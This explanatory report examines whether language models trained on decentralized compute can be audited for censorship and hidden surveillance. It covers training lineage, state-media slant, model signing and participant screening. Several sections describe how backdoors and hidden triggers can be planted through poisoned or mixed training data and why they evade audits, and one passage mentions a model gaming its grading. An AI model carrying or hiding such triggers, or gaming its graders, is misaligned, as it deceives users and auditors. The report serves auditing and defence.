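# Can models trained on decentralized compute be shown to be free of censorship or hidden surveillance?

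## How these models are trained, and what exactly is being claimed

Decentralized training means training one AI model over the internet on computers with separate owners, who don't need to trust one another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually trained in data centres that a single company owns or rents. Decentralized projects often use a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) to record who took part and to pay them. Supporters often say the resulting models are free of censorship and hidden surveillance because no one company or government controlled the training. Whether anyone can show this for a particular model depends on how it was trained and on which claim is meant, since people use the same words for several different claims.

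### Weights, pre-training and post-training

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what text comes next. Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 144 gigabytes.

Pre-training sets the weights, which start out random. The program reads a passage of text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), predicts each next token, and measures its error, called the loss. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Together, these results form the gradient, which the program uses to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It then repeats the process with the next passage. After about a trillion tokens, the result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does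 not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations or reward it for good answers, and this determines most of what it will decline to discuss. Pre-training also affects what it can discuss, since a model can hardly describe an event that its training text left out.

A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, so an instruction such as "refuse questions about this strike" does not appear as a line in the finished file, and inspecting the numbers one by one would not reveal it. This also makes backdoors possible. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or pattern. Someone who can slip examples into the training text, or alter the weights during training, may be able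 to plant one. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

### Dividing the work

Inside a data centre, thousands of chips swap gradients over very fast cables after every step. An ordinary internet line cannot carry 72 billion numbers every few seconds, so decentralized projects divide the work in one of two main ways. A participant is anyone who contributes a computer (the sources also say peer, node, worker or miner). Each participant either trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data and reports back only occasionally, or holds just some of the model's layers.

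In the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), every participant holds a full copy of the model and repeats the same cycle throughout. Participants start each cycle from identical weights, and each takes 30 training steps on its assigned text in a 20-minute window. A participant's update is its starting weights minus its final weights. To compress the update, the participant keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096 and describes each with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a factor of about 146. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes as a common remedy for the damage that compression does.

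Participants upload these compressed updates to online storage. Software that scores them selects at most 20 per round, and everyone downloads the selected ones and applies the same formula:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\widehat{\Delta}_r$$

Here θ is the weights, R is the number of selected participants, α is the step size, and the last symbol is participant r's compressed update. The exchange takes about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spend about 94.5% of their time training.

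The plain average is the important part of this formula for an auditor, because with it each participant in a full round supplies a twentieth of the change to the whole model. The other participants receive only a sparse list of numbers, under 2% of the full update, and never see the computation that produced it.

The run was permissionless, meaning that anyone could join without prior approval, unlike in a whitelisted run. In practice, the hardware requirement limited who could take part, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Over the whole run, which covered about 1.1 trillion tokens, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributing identities on the blockchain. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can change hands. The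 true number could also be lower, because the count doesn't rule out one owner holding several identities.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of a Covenant-sized machine at about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model by layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. One participant can therefore hold the bottom few layers and send its results over the internet to the next participant, while corrections travel back down the chain. The company's earlier contest required every miner to hold an entire model and paid only the winner. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) admit in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged contestants to hoard their models. The Orion-100B model, from mid-2026, spread 100 billion weights over 16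 stages with three single-chip machines at each stage, for a total of 48 chips at about $1.25 an hour each. Compression cut the data passing between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

A Covenant participant holds the whole model and can test it at any time, whereas a participant in a model split by layers holds only one slice and cannot. The machines on either side of that slice have to use the numbers it passes along unless somebody recomputes them, which leaves the system exposed. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-weight version to anyone in June 2025, overload and attacks brought the system down almost at once. The Orion-100B run used rented machines in five American data centres, and letting anyone join without permission is still listed as future work.

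In a more recent project, contestants competed to improve a model instead of sharing a single training run. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each contestant took the current best model, trained it however they liked on whatever data they liked, and submitted the result as a challenger. A challenger replaced the champion only if it predicted the same test passages better by a set margin, with a statistical safeguard against luck. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026 there were 2,163 such duels and 203 changes of champion. The released model is champion number 191. It and the earlier champions it was built on may each have been trained on text that only the trainer has seen. A challenger with a backdoor would still have won its duel if its predictions were better by the required margin.

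### How far the field has got

Covenant-72B was an advance on earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and Psyche Consilience had 40 billion, and both runs admitted only whitelisted participants. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, compares it to a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Clark also says training used about 160 chips at a time, while the leading laboratories use tens or hundreds of thousands.

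Developers have since begun work on larger models but have not finished any. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it for cost reasons after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. The company presents it as a test of the system. Teutonic-I, which ran on Subnet 3 of the Bittensor blockchain, where Covenant-72B had also run, is far smaller, at 8.6 billion weights, but scores 75.3% on MMLU. Its planned successor has about 110 billion weights, which were still random and untrained in August 2026, according to greyAll's copy of *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

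In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), by contrast, the participants are known institutions, among them BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. On 1 September 2026 the project reported that four sites in three countries had trained shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site's data stayed where it was. A first small base model is due at the end of 2026, and an attempt at frontier scale could follow from summer 2027 if the project gets the money and computers it needs. This arrangement helps an auditor because an identifiable institution answers for each contribution, but by design no one outside that institution can see the local data that shaped it.

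For comparison, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) documents a model with open architecture and code and 535 billion weights, which finished pre-training on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Only about 23 billion of its weights are active for any one token, so by the usual rule of thumb (active weights times tokens), its training took about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B's. Anyone who wants a model with an inspectable history therefore has alternatives to decentralized training, including larger models. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, Vance-Law and Bligen's October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center, reaches the compatible conclusion that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist everywhere else.

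### Who wants the assurance

People whose governments spy on their communications have the most at stake. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest with an AI assistant. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company can read the questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Such services also tend to require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which shuts out billions of people. Gladstein, who trains activists in AI tools with the Human Rights Foundation, concludes that activists need open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own machine.

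This is a strong argument about where a model should run, but it barely addresses who should train it, and it assumes the model itself behaves well. Gladstein writes that the dissident can work "with no fear of any information being leaked", which is true only if the software around the weights sends nothing out. Even then, the model's answers could be misleading. If it leaves a relevant law out of a protest plan without telling the user, that could do as much harm as leaking the plan. The risk is greater with the kind of tool Gladstein recommends and activists want, which is an agent that can write software and carry out tasks, because a hidden flaw could lead to harmful actions as well as bad text.

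The projects' own claims are mostly about control. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces the Psyche network behind Consilience, objects that concentrated development almost guarantees models built to "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'", and promises models that no single entity controls. Tapestry offers institutions and nations AI that they own and can adapt to their own priorities. Both promises concern who gets a say in making a model, but the dissident needs to know how the model behaves. A nation may well adapt a model to censor, and a model with many makers may have picked up biases from the text they all used.

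### Three meanings of "censorship-resistant"

Much of the confusion arises because calling a model "free of censorship" can mean that nobody can stop the training run, that nobody can withdraw the finished weights, or that the model does not suppress content. Only the last of these concerns the model's behaviour.

Nous Research uses "censorship-resistant" to describe Psyche's network, which coordinates training on the Solana blockchain so that no single company's server can end a run by going offline. Events on the Bittensor network suggest how much such a promise can still depend on people. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. *'It is decentralization theatre'* (The Block, 2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control over the network and had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves responded on social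 media without addressing the allegations. They remain one side's account, but nobody disputes that three people jointly held the keys to the network's upgrades. The updates for Covenant-72B also passed through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare.

Covenant AI had already released the model by then, so the quarrel could not affect it. The weights were published under the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, and a private copy keeps working whatever happens to the model's makers. Open weights resist censorship best in this sense. But published weights do not always amount to a usable model. Teutonic-I appeared without the files for its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and the model cannot run properly until someone identifies and publishes the matching one.

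None of this is evidence of what a model will say about a massacre or a head of state. Even if no government could halt a training run, somebody may have removed the subject from the training text. A single company can also train a model that discusses it freely. An auditor who asks about content and receives evidence about blockchains and licences should disregard that evidence and repeat the question.

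### Claims that a test could refute

"Free of censorship and hidden surveillance" is too broad to test as a single claim. It can be split into eight narrower claims, each of which a specific finding could refute. In this list, "steering" means answering a question but slanting or omitting facts, as opposed to refusing to answer.

| The claim | A finding that would refute it | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
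| No refusal on the named topics | The model declines a question but answers its counterpart about another country or party | Answers to matched questions |
| No steering by omission | Answers leave out facts that agreed reference works treat as central | Answers set against those works |
| No steering by slant | Wording, blame or doubt shifts with the government or group concerned | Matched questions, in several languages |
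| No refusal on a trigger | A particular word or pattern switches refusal on | The weights and the training record, as well as answers |
| No data leaves the machine | The software opens connections that the user did not ask for | Program code and network traffic |
| No user data hidden in outputs | Text or code from the model carries the user's information in a disguised form | Outputs from sessions that contain planted secrets |
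| No harmful actions through tools | An agent copies, sends or deletes something against the user's interest | Logs of the agent at work in a sealed test environment |
| No leakage of memorised data | The model reproduces private passages from its training text | Responses to the openings of known passages |

The censorship half of the table concerns the model's output, so the likely source of any problem is the weights. In the surveillance half, the source is often the program that loads the weights, because a file of numbers cannot open a network connection. Teutonic-I, for instance, will not run without custom code from the same web page as the weights, and Dendrite Holdings advise users to review that code first. Memorised data, in the last row, differs from the other risks because it harms the people whose text was used in training, who may never have used the model.

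Steering is harder to detect than refusal because a fluent but partial answer gives no obvious sign that anything is wrong. The results also depend on how the model is tested. In the Tapestry trials, extra training on culturally specific text changed a model's answers to surveys about values without significantly changing its behavior in open-ended use. An auditor who relied on questionnaires could therefore find a slant that rarely appears in practice, or miss one that does appear.

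### When is a refusal censorship?

If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, many people would call that basic safety, but some would call it censorship because they think adults should be free to read what they like. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on what the model did. The projects' own documents also differ on alignment. Nous Research puts the word "alignment" in quotation marks and describes it as something a closed company imposes. Teutonic-I's model card lists the lack of documented safety alignment first among the model's limitations and risks, and instructs deployers to add moderation.

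So the auditor has to name the topics and the standard before testing begins, because "the model is uncensored" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the model answers 400 specified questions about protests, police violence and named leaders in six countries as fully as an agreed set of reference works, and refuses none of them. The dissident and the chemist may both accept that standard even if they disagree about whether a model should answer questions about nerve agents. The standard should also cover unequal treatment, because a model that refuses to criticise only one party has a political slant, while one that refuses to criticise any politician is too restrictive, perhaps to the point of being useless.

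Anyone making the claim also has to specify which file it covers. Refusals mostly come from post-training, which may be done by different people from those who ran the pre-training. Covenant AI tuned the chat version of its model offline, outside the permissionless run, although its *Checkpoint-One* describes a platform meant to decentralize that stage as well. A chat version of Teutonic-I, *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, comes from a different account, and its makers warn users to expect further changes to the weights. A clean result for a base model is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that somebody else built on it, or about the same assistant a month later.

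### Who could be at fault

Averaging limits what a single participant can do in any one round. But the reported batch sizes and token count imply roughly 5,000 rounds for Covenant-72B, and a patient participant could have contributed to a large share of them. Several participants acting together have more influence. Five out of twenty supply a quarter of every change, and all five may be one person using different identities. How well the scoring of updates handles this is a question about screening. Nous Research says that how far an attacker could alter a run through small, steady distortions still "demands empirical study".

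Whoever coordinates a run sets its data, code and rules and decides which contributions count, and so has much more power than any participant. Covenant AI's team altered the training schedule midway because fewer machines had joined than it hoped, and later cut the factor α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. These were sensible, openly reported engineering decisions, but they show how much one team controls a run even when strangers supply the chips. Tapestry's description of itself has a similar tension between "no single authority over the run" and "centralized technical integration".

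Three more parties can affect the model without joining the run. The data curator chooses the text it is trained on, and most of Covenant-72B's text came from a public collection of web pages that others had assembled. The developer of the base model matters when a project starts from existing weights, because faults can carry over. Covenant AI pre-trained its own base model, but anyone who builds on it inherits whatever it contains. The host, who stores the file for download or runs the model for others, can replace or alter it. The copy of Teutonic-II mentioned above is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in a third party's account under the name "mimo-v2", which refers to the model's architecture and not to the project. The copy may be faithful, but a user can find out only by comparing it with the original.

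Decentralization may remove the single company that owns all the machines, but it keeps the other parties and adds the participants. Whether the resulting model is safer than a conventional one depends on how well somebody checks the participants, and on whether the coordinator leaves enough of a record for outsiders to check the coordinator too.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

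One example is enough to prove that a model censors, because an auditor can publish the question and the refusal, and others can repeat the test on the same weights. To prove that a model never censors, the auditor would have to cover every question anyone might ask.

Auditors can estimate an upper limit on a model's failure rate by testing it on a random sample of questions. If a model fails on a fraction p of questions, the chance that it answers n randomly drawn questions without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 answers without a failure give an auditor 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But this limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. A trigger is designed to be absent from ordinary questions, so passing any number of them is little evidence that a model has no trigger.

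It is not feasible to test every possible trigger. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ different three-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take around 570 years. A trigger can also be longer than three tokens, or it can be a topic or a style of writing, which no list of sequences captures.

Auditors can still make progress by narrowing the claim to specific questions, or by showing that nobody had the opportunity to build in censorship or surveillance, which requires a good record of the training. They can also physically prevent some kinds of harm. A laptop with no network connection can't send data while it stays offline, whatever the model's weights contain, although the user may later post text the model wrote.

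## Tracing the base model and the training data

Before testing a model, an auditor can list every stage that changed its weights, along with who chose the text and who ran the computation at each one. This is mostly reading, and it quickly shows how much of the training was decentralized. Hermes 4.3, an assistant with 36 billion weights from Nous Research, and Covenant-72B are useful to compare because their makers spread opposite halves of the training over the internet.

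| | Hermes 4.3 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pre-training text | ByteDance | Covenant AI, mostly from a public collection |
| Who ran the pre-training | ByteDance | Permissionless participants |
| Who chose the post-training text | Nous Research | Covenant AI, partly from public collections |
| Who ran the post-training | 24 nodes on the Psyche network | Covenant AI, offline |

For each model, many machines shared the computation of one stage, while one company at a time decided what the model would read.

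### Where the two models come from

*Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the model as Nous Research's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche, using nodes in data centres that communicated over the open internet. The announcement gives the number of nodes but not how many owners they had.

Post-training started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, which ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already pre-trained. Whatever the model learned about history and politics at that stage therefore came from text that ByteDance had selected. Nous Research names the base model but doesn't describe that text. Its model card, *Hermes 4.3*, says the post-training set has about 5 million samples and 60 billion tokens and calls it "newly synthesized", which suggests that other models generated much of it. The card doesn't name those models, which are also part of the lineage. Its claim that the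 model answers "without censorship" is based on a refusal benchmark, and a low refusal rate is no evidence about what ByteDance's text left out.

The Psyche network therefore provides no assurance about the stage at which the model acquired most of its knowledge, though this doesn't show that the base model censors anything. Benchmark results suggest that post-training may leave much of that knowledge unchanged. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Hermes 4.3 scores 6.0%, against 17.9% for the company's earlier Hermes 4 70B, which has a different, larger base model.

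Nous Research also trained Hermes 4.3 on centralized compute and published both versions. The Psyche version scored 0.4 to 5 points higher on all twelve benchmarks in the model card. An auditor can ask both versions the same political questions. If both avoid a subject, the likely cause is their shared base model or data. If only one does, the auditor should examine how and where it was trained, including the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), which differed between the two runs.

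The strangers who pre-trained Covenant-72B did not choose its training text. Lidin and colleagues took web pages from DCLM, a public collection, converted them in advance into about 1.09 trillion tokens, and stored these in files called shards. Each participant downloaded its assigned shards, and the scoring software penalised anyone whose update seemed to come from other data.

The company then chose a richer mixture of 14.2 billion tokens for the end of pre-training. About 27% of it was instruction examples and about 20% synthetic web text, and the rest was code, mathematics and ordinary web pages. The "base" model was therefore trained on nearly 4 billion tokens of instruction examples, perhaps including some refusals, before post-training officially began, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a base model is free of assistant-like behavior.

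Covenant AI itself ran the chat training, which used a further 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and similar material. The late mixture and the chat data together make up about 2.6% of all the training data, but most of the model's refusals probably come from them. Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the final base and chat models. If the chat model refuses a question, an auditor can test the same question on the earlier versions to find the stage at which the refusal first appears.

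In the same list for Teutonic-I, with its long line of privately trained champions, most of the entries would be blank.

### How censorship gets in without an attacker

A model can be slanted even if every party on the list is honest, because governments influence what people publish and pre-training text comes largely from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. It reports six studies, five of them on China, and each supports a different step in the argument.

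The researchers first examined CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared so many five-word sequences with these articles that human readers generally suspected copying. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

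Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would leave most of the material in place. Filtering also can't restore critical text that censors deleted before a web crawler could copy it, and the deleted pages don't appear in a list of the dataset's contents.

Companies might still have filtered this text out of their training data, which outsiders can't inspect. So the researchers gave five commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases typical of state-coordinated media, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

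In an experiment, the researchers continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese text, using one of three sets of Chinese documents: articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other CulturaX pages. They then gave each version the same standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

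This experiment is the causal part of the evidence, because the researchers changed the training text and the answers changed. The matched comparison also makes it unlikely that the subject matter alone was responsible. But the experiment shows causation only for small open models. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for a general audience, the researchers urge caution because models respond more strongly to recently added documents, and the scripted articles were added late in this experiment. In a real training run, they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

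The experiment matters for a model like Hermes 4.3 because the slant survived post-training. A developer who post-trains someone else's base model to be helpful may pass on a slant without knowing it. However, ordinary English post-training wasn't designed to remove the slant, and a developer who looked for one might be more successful at removing it.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and to some extent to English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In a test with GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language, and picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time.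 For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. When another language model judged the answers, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

Here the researchers controlled the language of the question, so they can say that the language caused the difference. They have weaker evidence that state media caused it, because Chinese writing produced without official involvement may also be more sympathetic to China.

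The cross-national audit is correlational. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language, with about 134 questions for each. Where the press is less free, models' answers in the country's own language tend to favour its rulers more than their answers in English do. The result held when the comparison language was Chinese or Spanish. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, any of which could affect what people write. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. They have no evidence that governments set out to influence the models.

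Those tests used models that are now old. *Model Audit*, part of the study's companion website, put 828 political questions about six countries to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. A panel of six language models judged the answers. In Chinese, all nine models were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions. Several judges were also among the models tested, a weakness that random ordering and the mixed panel reduce.

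The audit also shows that comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant they share. A direct comparison between models ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most pro-China in both languages, but its Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, close to an even split, because its English answers were already strongly pro-government. An auditor therefore also needs a fixed standard, such as the agreed reference works suggested earlier. The researchers also left out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That makes sense when measuring slant, but anyone checking for censorship would have to count those refusals.

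In a companion test in *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models completed more of the state-media phrases than older ones. Part of the increase may come from the method, because only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment.

None of the audited models came from decentralized training, and the figures don't apply directly to models that did. Most of Covenant-72B's text comes from DCLM, which is filtered for English, so the 1.64% share found in Chinese CulturaX is a poor guide to the share in DCLM. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who owns the computers, and because DCLM is public, anyone with the scripted articles could run the same comparison on it.

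### What a signature proves

The lineage above relies on the companies' own accounts. Cryptography can make such accounts harder to alter, but not more truthful.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. To sign a model, its maker hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A user checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one manifest for all the files because a model needs its tokenizer and configuration files as well as its weights, and parts signed separately can end up mismatched.

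A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them. A user who knows which key to expect would therefore catch a download site that swapped the weights. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes security researchers uploading malicious models to Hugging Face under names that suggested Meta's Llama, to show that a familiar name doesn't protect users.

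Besides hashes, a signed statement can include claims that a model came from a certain process and data, or that it reached a certain score on a test. In the Coalition's scheme, each of these claims ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, and if the claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting A. This gives a company with a reputation a reason to be honest, but it does much less to restrain an anonymous participant, who can abandon one identity and register another. In a permissionless run, the coordinator's signature therefore gives users more assurance than signatures from the people who supplied the chips.

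The Coalition states that signing does not guarantee fairness or robustness. Signing also does not detect tampering that happened earlier. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint from which training later resumed. A signature applied at the end of that training would still have been valid.

Manifests work the same way for training text. Covenant AI's shards are fixed files, so a signed list of their hashes would let outsiders confirm that they are reading the text the coordinator says it used. The list would not show that the text is harmless, because propaganda can be hashed like any other text. Confirming that participants trained on the listed text would require separate checks on the computation.

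The standard for signing models is ready to use, but signed records of a model's history are not. OpenSSF released version 1 of its signing tool in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the underlying format that June. Version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys around October, and in July 2026 version 1.2 was due soon. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). The model-sharing site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF to sign models on upload and check the signatures on its servers.

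The features that would help most with tracing lineage are still planned. OpenSSF wants version 2 to keep many signed statements together, for example that one model is a compressed copy of another, and to extend signing to datasets. The contributors haven't settled on a format. One proposal gives each statement its own line in a file, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. That could hide an embarrassing test from an auditor. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of signatures from training data to each answer. HeThedraft also observes that CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for listing a model's ingredients, don't provide cryptographic proof of what they list.

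### Who publishes the data

A manifest is of little use to an auditor who can't get the files it lists, and most makers of open models don't release their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) examined sixteen notable open releases. None included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for, which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone don't give people the access they need to study a system.

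Mozilla's count covers prominent releases, but some other models are more open. Its report praises a Swiss public consortium that released a national model, Apertus, with its weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index rates Apertus and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as much more open than Llama. Apertus was trained on public supercomputers, not on a decentralized network.

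Covenant-72B's training data can be partly traced. Anyone can download the web collection behind most of its training, but Lidin and colleagues describe much of the late mixture and chat data only by type. For Hermes 4.3, the gap in disclosure begins with the base model. A user whose only concern is what a model was trained on would do better with Apertus or OLMo than with either of these models.

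If the training data is open, an auditor can check it for missing material as well as propaganda. For a claim that covers 400 questions about protests and police violence, the auditor can count the documents that mention each event and break the counts down by language and type of source. Very low counts would suggest gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Why reading the data does not settle behaviour

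A tiny part of a training set can be enough to compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size, even though the largest were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

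If 250 documents were also enough for Covenant-72B, which is an extrapolation, random sampling would be impractical. The model's web text contains about a billion documents, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. By the 3/n rule given earlier, an auditor would have to read about 13 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250. Software can scan the whole collection, but someone has to specify what to search for.

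Even reading all the training data may not reveal a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that training examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with harmless examples. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists that the model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

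Every example in that training set is a list of numbers, so a reader could check all 105,000 and find nothing wrong. This hidden transfer, called subliminal learning, requires the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it to start from the same weights. This is another reason to ask which models wrote a synthetic post-training set.

In the original 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always occur together. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training therefore can't separate them and mostly attaches the German habit to the task. The added examples show the same task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the predictor of German. Longer training wasn't the cause, because the same number of steps on the original lists alone still produced no German.

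Other experiments gave similar results without hidden transfer. Models trained on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book sometimes answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In one model, adding examples with current bird names for other users raised the rate of such answers to a user named Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%, though the researchers found their automated judge lenient. In a third experiment, the training examples showed a model gaming its grading under a special instruction. Mixing in normal answers raised the rate of misaligned replies under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at about its level before training.

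The researchers used language models of only 4 and 8 billion weights, built the poisoned data themselves, and didn't test pre-training. The effect also weakened as the added examples became less like the poisoned ones. The results therefore don't show that web text in general is full of dormant backdoors. They do undermine a common way of checking data, in which reviewers clear each source separately and then combine the sources that passed, because a test of one source can't rule out an effect that appears only in the mixture. A better check would be to train a small model on the whole mixture and test that model, although a small model may not behave like a large one.

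This is awkward for a project such as Tapestry, whose institutions don't share their data. Every institution could examine its own data honestly and find nothing, and the shared model might still learn something none of them could have detected alone. Clarke and colleagues didn't test training in which sites exchange weights without pooling their text, as Tapestry's do, so we don't know whether the effect would still occur.

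## Screening what each participant contributes

A complete and harmless list of training data doesn't show what participants did with the data. In a permissionless run, strangers send in compressed updates about every 20 minutes, and the software that selects among them has to work quickly and with little compute. Engineers designed most of these checks to keep out participants who are lazy, faulty or openly destructive. A participant who trains the model properly but also plants a hidden refusal in it is harder to detect.

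### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B used a screening system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and reports its first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. One or more computers called validators score the participants' work. Each validator's operator deposits some of the network's tokens and can lose part of that deposit for dishonest scoring. In the first run, the validator with the largest deposit published the list of selected participants, so a single operator decided whose work counted.

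The validator starts with checks that take little compute, so it can run them on many participants. Each update has to arrive within a set time window and in the right format. Each participant also sends a tiny sample of its current weights, which the validator uses to estimate how far the participant's copy has drifted from the shared model.

For a smaller random group of participants, the validator then measures whether each update improves the model. It takes a small batch of text D, applies a scaled-down version of the update Δ to the shared weights θ, and compares the loss L before and after:

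$$\text{score}(\Delta) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta,\, D)$$

Here β is a small step size. A positive score means that the model predicts the batch better with the update than without it.

The validator does this twice, on random text and on the text it assigned to that participant. An update should improve the model more on the assigned text if the participant trained on it, but not if they copied someone else's update. In the Covenant-72B run, participants whose updates improved the model more on random text received a negative score.

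Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, so instead of using them directly, the validator ranks the participants it tested together and adjusts a long-running rating for each one. It does this with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. The rating and the participant's record on assigned text together determine who is selected and how much they earn. The software then scales each selected update relative to the median size of the updates, so nobody can dominate the average by sending very large numbers. Lidin and colleagues added this median rule for Covenant-72B. The earlier run had scaled all updates to equal size.

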